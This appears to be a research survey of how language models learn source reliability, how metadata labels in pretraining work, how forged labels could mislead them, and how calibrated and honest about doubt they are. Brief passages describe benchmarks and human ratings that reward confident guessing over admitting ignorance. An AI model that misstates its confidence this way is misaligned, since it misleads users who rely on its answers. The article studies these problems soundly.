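A model can most likely learn a source's reliability in training if the source has a consistent label and other text repeatedly confirms or contradicts its claims. We have much less reason to think that models do this with the names on ordinary web pages. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data and left realistic text to later work. A better test would use realistic documents from two sources that disagree, one with a good record and one with a bad record, and vary how many documents each contributes. This could show how many documents from the less reliable source it takes to outweigh the more reliable one.

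### Adding web addresses in pretraining

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put real labels on realistic text, but their aim was to help models learn more from the same amount of text. For the first 90% of training, they put a line with the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, above each document. The model could use this line to predict the document, but they left the line itself out of the loss. For the last 10%, they removed the labels so that the model would also work on text without them.

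A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, scored an average of 56.7 on ten standard tests. Without labels, the same model scored 55.7 and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so labels reduced the training text needed for that score by a third. Gao and colleagues found gains with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three different web corpora, but they had the resources to run each experiment only once.

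They also tried other labels on the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| Label above each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Ending of the domain only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| A topic of two or three words, written by a language model | 56.6 |

The random strings did as well as the real domain names, so the labels didn't have to be meaningful. Giving documents from the same website the same label was enough.

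Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared kinds of label on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value. They mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training instead of saving the unlabelled ones for the end. A model trained with full web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Quality scores from 3 to 5 didn't help, and neither did labels drawn from 576 combinations of topic and format. Fan and colleagues also tried the method of Gao and colleagues and failed to reproduce its benefit, possibly because they used a different corpus, models and testing software.

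The earlier scores and topics had probably been too coarse. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) gave quality scores to one decimal place, and these reduced the training text needed by as much as web addresses did. Open-ended topic descriptions from a language model saved about 20 billion tokens out of 100 billion. The domain name alone gave part of the benefit of the full web address, and so did the rest of the address after it. The opening "https://" gave none, although the models directed much of their attention to it.

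### When labels hurt

A model can come to depend on source labels. When Gao and colleagues kept the labels on throughout training, the model's average score on unlabelled tests fell to 50.3, well below that of a model trained without labels.

Adding more labels does not always help either. In the first study by Fan and colleagues, a model trained with both web addresses and coarse quality scores did slightly worse than one trained without labels, scoring 46.1 against 46.7 on nine tests. Their second study combined addresses and the finer scores, which had each helped separately. The model learned faster at first but had lost its lead by the end of training.

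Labels may also help more with long prompts than with short ones. In the first study by Fan and colleagues, web addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points when prompts included five worked examples, but only 0.2 points when they included none.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, looked for the reason using artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Their strings came from 32 grammars, each made by choosing one of two sets of rules at each of five levels. Half of the training strings had labels that revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of a string without a label and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

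| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Labels for three levels | Labels for all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

The models trained with detailed labels couldn't identify the grammar from only five symbols. They caught up when the prompt contained more evidence. Presumably a model that often has a label has less need to learn to recognise a grammar from a few symbols.

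Labelled training might do worst on short prompts without labels, such as a tourist's question about a bridge. The danger is probably smaller in ordinary language than in these grammars, since in tests by Fan and colleagues, web addresses made little difference on short prompts and didn't lower the average.

### Why faster learning does not show better-placed trust

Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models trained with source labels learn faster. The model may learn to give priority to documents from useful sources, or the labels may simply help it organise a large corpus, without any knowledge of which groups of documents are better. Their results fit both explanations, so faster learning doesn't show that the model has learned which websites to believe.

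A topic label such as "technology leader biography" helped almost as much as a domain name, though it contains no information about who wrote the page. Fan and colleagues got a smaller gain, about 0.4 points, from five extra tokens that were the same on every document and so carried no information. Part of the advantage of a full web address may also come from copying. The last part of the address often summarises the page, so the model can copy some of the page's words from it, which lowers the training loss without teaching the model anything about the site.

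The random strings show that a model doesn't need a website's name to benefit from labels. It could still be using the website's record, because it could learn that documents under a certain string tend to be useful, just as it did with the random labels in the experiment on aliases.

TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used, covers common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with labels, but it also rose to 37.8 when they trained the model without labels on 80 billion more tokens. A difference of less than a point in single runs means little, so the improvement with labels may be no more than any better-trained model would show.

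Fan and colleagues found that models trained with web addresses carried more information about a document's quality in their internal activity. "Quality" here meant educational value as another model had rated it, not accuracy. They write that they still don't clearly understand why labels work.

None of these studies tested what a model does when a reliable website and an unreliable one disagree. To find out whether labels help a model trust the right sources, researchers could train two models on the same corpus, one with labels and one without, and compare their answers on questions where a few reliable pages contradict a mistake found on many unreliable ones. If labels only speed up learning, the model trained with them might learn the common mistake sooner.

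### Forged, missing and coarse labels

Even a model that used labels well would depend on their being accurate, and a forger gains more by copying the label of a more reputable source. Suppose a corpus has 900 pages with an archive's label, and 90% of their dates are right. A forger adds 100 pages with the same label, all with wrong dates. The share of correct dates under the label falls only to 81%, so a model that relies on that share would still treat each forged date as probably right.

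Some labels are easier to forge than others. Anyone can write "from the city archive" at the top of a page. A domain name is harder to fake, because the collecting program records where it found the page, but someone can buy a lapsed domain or break into a website. A label's format also affects how easily it can be forged. Gao and colleagues wrote their labels as ordinary text, so a page could imitate them by opening with a second label that names Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues enclosed theirs in special tokens, and developers can prevent a page's text from producing those tokens.

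A forger may not even need the name of a real source. After training their model, Gao and colleagues put the address of an invented quiz website above the questions in a common-sense test. The model's accuracy rose by about six points with no worked examples in the prompt. It had presumably learned what kind of text to expect from addresses like this one. If invented addresses have a similar effect when a model trains on new pages, a site with "archive" in its name could benefit from the record of real archives.

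Source labels can also be missing or fail to show where a text originated. If a travel site copies an article from an archive, the copy carries the travel site's label or none. Many sites are also too small to establish a track record. In the main corpus of Gao and colleagues, the most common 2% of domains, each with more than about 100 documents, supplied 65% of the text, so about a third came from domains with fewer documents. If the result with the unfamiliar label holds more widely, a model won't necessarily be cautious about such sites, and might even learn more readily from a new domain than from an established one.

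A genuine label can also mislead when it covers unreliable text along with reliable text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by adding exceptions to the first stage of their experiment, so that 95% of the definitions under each label behaved as usual and 5% did the opposite. The model internalised the false definitions under the good label more than the true ones under the bad label, even though the training text included answers that contradicted those false definitions. Similarly, a model that has learned to trust a travel site for its accurate ferry times could also believe the wrong date the site gives for a bridge.

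A full web address could separate a site's ferry pages from its history pages, though each label would then cover fewer claims.

### What a signature can certify

Digital signatures offer some protection against forgery. An archive keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Software computes a short fingerprint of a page and uses the secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the page. If someone changes 1932 to 1923 on the page, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

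The C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies began developing in 2021, uses signatures of this kind to record the history of files, mainly images, audio and video. The record can list the device or program that made the file and any later edits. In principle, developers could check these records before training and give a source label only to documents that pass. The model would see only the label, so it would rely on the developers' checks.

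A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this content. Like a calculation, the check doesn't rest on anybody's word. But the belief that the key belongs to the city archive usually rests on another organisation's word, which a reductionist would count as more testimony. A thief who stole the key could also produce valid signatures.

Signed records could help detect copying. If the three travel writers had each recorded where they got the date, software could trace all three pages to the same earlier page and count them as one source. But a writer can leave that entry out, so its absence doesn't prove that the writer copied nothing. Most web pages have no signed record, and many programs delete such records when they resize or convert a file. Treating unsigned pages as unreliable would therefore penalise many honest writers.

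A signature does not certify that a statement is true. If the archivist typed 1932 by mistake, the archive's signature would still protect the mistake from any later change.

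## Whether models use what they know about sources

Suppose the tourist pastes all four pages about the bridge into the prompt, each with a genuine label. He asks which website is the best authority on the city's history, and the model names the archive. He then asks when the bridge opened, and the model answers "1923", which comes from the other pages rather than the archive.

### Recognising a reliable source and relying on it

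Trust based on reasons requires recognizing those reasons and using them. Philosophers distinguish between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. The fan may know that her friend is an excellent reporter, but believe the friend's report only because she wanted her team to win. She would have believed the same news from anybody, so her knowledge about her friend does not support her belief.

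Conversely, a model might usually give the archive's dates without being able to identify archives as better sources than travel sites. That could satisfy a reliabilist, but not anyone who thinks the model needs a reason to trust the archive.

Researchers can test whether a model recognizes reliable sources by asking it which source is better. To test whether it uses that knowledge, they can change how reliable a source appears, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's conclusion changes.

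Nearly all such experiments put the source's name in the prompt, next to its claim. They can reveal what a model learned about sources in training, but not whether that knowledge affected which claims it internalised. The model may have read an archive's page before it had learned anything about archives. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) suggests that pretraining also explains why models handle sources badly in prompts, since it rarely shows them a document's origin or several documents on the same subject together.

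A model that fails to use source information in its prompt may still have been influenced by sources during training. The model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained favoured claims with the reliable label, though it apparently kept no accessible record of each claim's source.

### News sites with good and bad reputations

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a news site had given a particular figure, and asked what it thought now. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. They used 132 real news sites, with reliability scores that combine the ratings of several organisations, and ran about 670,000 trials.

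If P₁ is the model's first answer and P₂ its second, the size of the change is

Δ = |P₁ − P₂|.

Source discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and the site's reliability score. It would be 1 if a model always moved further for a more reliable site, and 0 if reliability made no difference. The 13 models scored between 0.019 and 0.06. In comparisons between trials with the same question and figure but different sites, the models moved further for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%.

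Popularity had a larger effect than reliability, but both correlations were very small (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. They measured popularity by PageRank, which *Knowledge-Based Trust* had found to be a poor guide to accuracy.

GPT-5, the newest large model tested, kept a correct answer 92% of the time when shown a false figure, the best result of the 13 models. Yet its source discernment was 0.032, lower than the older GPT-4o's 0.06. The two results may be connected, because a model that is sure of a correct answer has good reason to ignore reliable and unreliable sites alike. The models kept their first answer in nearly half of all trials, so even an ideal model would have scored well below 1. But this doesn't explain why reliability mattered so little when the models did change their answers.

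A model could fail because it misjudges the sites or because it doesn't apply its judgement. To separate these, the researchers prompted the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change its answer more for more reliable sites. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside scores, so they were partly accurate but included many mistakes. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.089 with the outside scores and 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so the models applied even their own ratings inconsistently.

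The 0.46 may be too high. The models rated each site after seeing its claim, so an absurd-looking number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the change, even if the site's reputation played no part. The prompt also included an instruction to take reliability into account, which users seldom give.

### A name that carries no information

In this experiment, the researchers paired sites with figures so that a respected newspaper was as likely as a fringe website to be wrong by a factor of three. A model that ignored the sites' names would have lost no accuracy, so the models arguably did the right thing.

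Ashkinaze and colleagues defend the design by arguing that varying a site's reliability and a claim's accuracy independently let them measure the effect of each. In real misinformation, unreliable sites make more false claims, so a model that responded only to a claim's implausibility would seem to be responding to the site's reliability.

This defence works for what the researchers set out to measure. The models had no way to detect that the names were uninformative, and outside the experiment such names do carry information. But the design can't show how much more accurate a model would be if it took sources into account, because that would require claims the sites had really made.

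The models may also have doubted that the site made the statement, since they had only a user's word for it. The researchers therefore told two of the smaller models that they had searched the web and verified the site's statement, or presented the statement as a search result. Neither change made a significant difference.

It is also unclear how much a news site's general reputation should count on these questions. A respected newspaper has no special access to Angola's pupil-teacher ratio in 1984. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility can depend on the claim, and say that nobody has large-scale ratings that account for this.

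### When the worst source is the only one

Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from the Encyclopedia Britannica to a fan fiction website. Each document included a web address, and the researchers told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. When the encyclopedia and a piece of fan fiction gave different figures, GPT-4o failed to give the encyclopedia's figure 24% of the time. o3, which reasons at length before answering, failed about 3% of the time.

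But when the fan fiction was the only document that answered the question, both models repeated its figure 99.8% of the time, even though the instructions told them to reply "I don't know" if they had no reliable information. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the others but still repeated it 71% of the time. Yet all the models could correctly state which sources were better.

In one case, Gemini had to write a factual summary from several documents, one of which was fan fiction. Its written reasoning described the fan fiction as creative writing to use with caution, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in that story.

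These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. But the contrast supports the idea that a claim's source influences a model mainly when sources disagree, which would leave the model most vulnerable in data voids.

### Governments, newspapers and repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented sources, so that no model could have learned anything about them individually. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, organisation or other subject that disagreed on one detail, such as the person's nationality. They first recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer without any sources, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured the change:

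source preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources).

The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Because the sources were fictional, these preferences must come from what the models had learned about these types of source.

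The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any claims. Across 195 comparisons, the models usually preferred the same source as when they had chosen between claims, but more strongly. In 38 of the comparisons, they preferred the other source.

Repetition could overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set a claim from a government agency against one from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

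| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it | Claim the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that named two users | 6.2 points | Government |

A second user might have checked the claim independently, but a second copy from the same user adds no evidence. Yet the models responded strongly to a repeated table and only slightly to a second name, which is almost the reverse of what they should do. If the three travel pages all contained the same paragraph, models like these might well prefer 1923 to the archive's date, even if they could see every label.

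Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then tried further training on a small model, Gemma-3-4B. They kept an unchanged copy as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R).

Here U is a prompt in which each claim appears once, R is the same prompt with one claim repeated, and D measures how far the student's and teacher's probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences. The second trains the student to treat R as the teacher treats U.

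This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government claim competed with one that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government claim. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so its effect carried over to new kinds of source.

The method makes a model consistent with its earlier preferences, whether or not those were sound. Schuster and colleagues caution that no ranking of sources is right in every context, and that outside interests can take control of institutions. The training also reduced the difference in how the model treated two separate tables from two users and one table with both names, which is an improvement only if one user copied the other.

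### Exchanging two track records

General reputations are a crude guide to reliability. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models explicit track records instead. In one of their invented cases, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Trusted checks have confirmed seven of one observer's eight earlier reports, but only four of the other's. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

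One request asked the model which observer had the better record. A separate request, with no trace of the first, asked which location the evidence supported better. Let B be the location that the second observer reports. The effect of the exchange is

P(model chooses B when the second observer has the better record) − P(model chooses B when the first observer does).

The measure is 100 points if the model always sides with the observer who has the better record, and 0 if the exchange makes no difference. The last two columns of the table show how much more often a model chose an answer when the reports traced back to separate original records instead of a shared one.

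| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging records | Independence, mixed cases | Independence, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 42.3 |

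All six models could almost always identify the better record. Exchanging the records never changed Qwen3.8-27B's choices in the 300 main cases but completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's. Confusion about the records can't explain the low scores. The effect was still 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer both before and after the exchange.

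If we take the records at face value, the better observer's report has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the other's has a ratio of 1. If these reports were the only evidence, a model should side with the better observer every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. But each case also began with a trusted record of where the binder had been earlier in the day, and the later reports only partly identified the binder, so a model could reasonably give both reports little weight. The researchers set no correct answer for these cases, and they warn that a stronger response to one kind of evidence isn't necessarily better.

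Qwen3.5-27B probably had no such policy, because a clearer presentation changed its behaviour. In a follow-up with all 500 cases, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of exchanging records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Laying out the same facts by source and adding a general rule about weighing past reliability, evidence quality and independence raised it to 64.4 points. Neither change added any evidence. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point throughout.

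Even when a prompt gives a model a reason to trust a source and the model can state that reason, the model may still need an instruction before the reason affects its answer. No one adds such an instruction to each page during pretraining.

### Whether two reports have the same origin

The models ranked differently on the two tests of independence than on the exchange of track records. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to track records but responded more than any other model to whether reports had separate origins. GPT-6 Sol responded perfectly to track records, but in the mixed cases the origin of the reports changed its choices by less than a point.

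In the mixed cases, the observers' records and the quality of the evidence also varied. The observers' records alone moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points, so other factors could have little further effect. The isolated test always used two messages from two messengers and changed only whether they passed on one original record or two. That change moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points. A single score for "sensitivity to independence" would therefore be misleading, because a model's response depends on what other evidence it has.

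The four pages about the bridge call for both kinds of sensitivity: to the archive's better record and to the travel sites' shared origin.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated a single report without adding a new source. This shifted the answers of GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.5-27B by less than three points, but it shifted Claude Opus 4.7's by 17 points towards the repeated answer and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points away from it. The reversal that Schuster and colleagues found may therefore be less common in newer models, although their experiment repeated whole tables and measured probabilities instead of final choices.

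### Experts and stated reliability

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, then repeated each question with an added sentence about someone else's choice. In cases the models had first answered correctly, they switched to a particular wrong option 41.1% of the time when told that a subject expert had chosen it, and 12.5% of the time when told that most people had.

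Deferring to an expert isn't always a mistake. The models had no way of knowing that the researchers had made up the expert's choice, and some of their own correct answers may have been guesses. A more revealing test described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time:

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
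| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The figures show how often each model gave up a correct answer for the source's wrong one. Qwen3-32B followed a source that was usually wrong as often as one that was usually right. GPT-5.4 also responded little to the number, as it had to track records in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but this did less harm because it seldom followed the source at all. Ravikiran and Vohra had turned off extended reasoning where they could, and models that reason before answering might use the number more.

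### A good record in one subject

A source's record should count for more on some questions than on others. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested whether models treat records this way, using an imaginary village where two people forecast the river's level. Over 20 weeks, one was right 18 times and the other 10. Six models then rated the truth of various claims from 0 to 100, with one forecaster or the other endorsing each claim. The difference between the two ratings shows how much weight the models gave the better record.

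All six models rated new forecasts about the river higher when the better forecaster endorsed them, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. Five of them did the same for claims about the hidden natural causes of local events, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, with differences of 18.2 to 30.3 points. For claims about spiritual causes, such as the spirits of a burial ground, the differences were at most 5.8 points.

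Models may have found the spiritual claims too implausible for anyone's endorsement to matter. Guan therefore repeated the test, this time setting it in a village where spirits exist. Four of the five models still gave the better record more weight for claims about natural causes than for claims about spiritual ones. The fifth, Qwen3.5-27B, no longer showed this difference.

A good record of forecasting a river may not count for much on natural causes either, because someone can forecast the river by reading a marked post in the water, which reveals nothing about fevers. Yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster about as much extra credit on natural causes as on the river itself. Llama-3.3-70B gave almost none on natural causes, which seems more careful, but it also gave none on other facts about the river, such as whether the ford was deeper before the village built its bridge.

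## Calibrated confidence in learned claims

If the tourist asks about the bridge without pasting in any pages, the model has no sources to compare and can only answer from its weights. It may still be more or less confident in its answer. That confidence would help the tourist if the model were calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence were right.

### Measuring calibration

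Suppose a developer asks a model for the opening dates of 100 bridges and its confidence in each, then checks the answers against city records:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The model is overconfident only in the last row. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

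A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated. A model that put 71% on all 100 dates would have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which dates to doubt. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.198, and the one that always gives 71% scores 0.206.

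Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways:

- Token probability is the probability the network computes for the words of its answer.
- Stated confidence is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Agreement is the share of replies that give the same answer when someone asks the same question many times.

Each of these measures has a weakness. Token probability depends on wording, since it is divided between answers such as "1923" and "in the early 1920s". A stated confidence is predicted text, and may reflect how people usually talk more than how often the model is right. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the older model GPT-4o stated an average confidence of about 92% on both trivia questions and school mathematics problems, but got 94% of the trivia and 24% of the mathematics right. Agreement can be high because a model has learned a mistake thoroughly.

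### Why training matches the corpus

With four pages about the bridge, the average loss was lowest when the model gave 1923 a probability of three quarters. The same holds for any frequency. If a share q of the pages gives a certain date and the model gives it a probability of p, the average loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its slope is

L′(p) = (p − q) ÷ [p(1 − p)].

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. If there are many possible continuations with frequencies qᵢ, the loss exceeds its minimum by the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). That sum is zero when every pᵢ equals qᵢ and positive otherwise.

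A real network can't set every probability separately, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect rough calibration. Suppose the statements to which a model gives more than a certain probability make up 40% of the text, but the model gives them only 30% in total. Multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor, and shrinking the rest to fit, would lower the loss until the total reached 40%. If the network is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment, training should remove the mismatch. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which the paper reproduces, fit this argument. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

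But this is calibration to how often pages state a claim. A model trained on the four pages gives 1932 a probability of 0.25, whereas weighing the sources by reliability and allowing for copying gave 0.86. Across 100 bridges with the same pattern of pages and the same reliabilities, the archive's date would be correct for about 86. A model that gave each of the archive's dates 25% would exactly match how often a randomly chosen page gives that date, but would be 61 points too low as an estimate of how often those dates are correct.

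### What could close the gap

The four pages don't contain the missing information, but developers could provide it by fine-tuning the model on bridges whose dates somebody has checked. The loss would then be lowest when the model's predictions matched the checked dates instead of the page counts. This would help with the old bridge only if the model could detect what the checked cases had in common with it, such as a lone archive disagreeing with several travel sites. Source labels might make that easier.

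Another method, which takes less compute, leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the confidence afterwards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked small open models whether their own answers were right, then used checked questions to fit a curve from each model's judgement to the share of answers that were right. On a scale that penalised errors, answering whenever the uncorrected judgement exceeded 75% scored worse than never answering. For one model, 100 checked questions were too few for the corrected judgement to beat never answering, but 200 were enough.

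The correction doesn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted the curve on a general trivia set and applied it to a set that covered popular and obscure subjects equally, the model again scored worse at the same 75% threshold than it would have by never answering. The curve also never changes which of two answers is rated more probable. It could lower the model's excessive confidence in 1923, but it could not make 1932 the more probable date. The model would need evidence about the sources or the bridge itself to do that.

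### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on a corpus with no errors can still make errors. Kalai and Vempala proved this for arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from any rule, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 statements of such facts, and 2,000 of them occur only once. In 1953 I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a rule for estimating how much of any further text will consist of facts not yet seen. The estimate is the share of statements seen only once, which here is 20%. A calibrated model therefore leaves about 20% of its probability for statements that aren't in the corpus. It has no way to identify the true ones, and nearly all the plausible ones are false, so about 20% of the statements it generates will be false.

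In the simplest version of the theorem, with a probability of at least 99%,

share of false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents. With a million documents, half the facts seen once, a million possible falsehoods for every truth and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

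The model may correctly reproduce every fact that appears only once in its training corpus. The number of such facts matters because it indicates how many facts the corpus lacks.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The documents are a random sample from a source that doesn't change, and everything in them is true.
- Each document contains at most one fact.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
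- After training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

Dropping the assumption that the text is true would presumably make matters worse. The fourth assumption is more doubtful, because a model can guess what someone ate for lunch if that person always eats the same thing. Kalai and Vempala also prove weaker versions of their result that relax this assumption, but *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of these versions guarantees nothing once the corpus becomes too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

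A birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the formula subtracts 300/364, or 0.82, which leaves no useful guarantee. The 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proves a version that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as an answer. This version subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of 100 million examples give a person's birthday that appears in no other example, a calibrated model will be wrong at least 18% of the time.

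Neither result applies to facts like the capital of Peru, which appears on many pages, or to sums, which follow rules. The results also don't explain why models have invented so many book titles, since most books are mentioned several times. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. A program can avoid errors entirely by looking up answers in a database and replying "I don't know" when it finds none, but it would predict text poorly.

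If a model makes up a birthday, even a completely trustworthy corpus contains no testimony to support it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the higher expected score. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

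The proposed remedy is to state the cost of an error in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs three points. A model that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering and should abstain.

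In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if it judged them inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with errors at −1, without safeguard | Score with errors at −1, with safeguard |
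|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, while one who penalised errors would adopt it. The researchers also told the models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of a point, which creates the same incentives as deducting three or nine points for an error. The models abstained more at the higher reward, but without the safeguard, all four would still have scored higher by never answering.

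*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument but notes that it is stronger for multiple-choice tests, where a random guess has a real chance of being right. On an open-ended question, a guess scores almost nothing on average if the model has no idea of the answer.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, puts more of the blame on training with human ratings, because raters prefer fluent, confident answers to admissions of doubt. DeVilling also objects that calibration isn't enough. Suppose a model is internally 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, its users never learn of the doubt. Stating its confidence would fix this, if the stated confidence matched the internal confidence.

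A more practical difficulty is that models may not follow a stated threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than a percentage point with that line and slightly reduced it without the line. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, the threshold hardly affected whether they gave it.

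Moon then fine-tuned one model to follow thresholds. At a 75% threshold it answered only 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the stakes, so size or better training may help. Everyday use poses a different problem, because people seldom tell a model how serious an error would be.

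### How well calibrated recent models are

The best models of early 2026 were fairly well calibrated on ordinary test questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, with 76% of answers right, and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 83% right. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had errors of 0.124 and 0.198, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.344. A human tester was better calibrated than any model.

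A model can be relatively well calibrated even when it is often wrong. On the proof gap-filling task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time, but its calibration error of 0.13 was among the three lowest.

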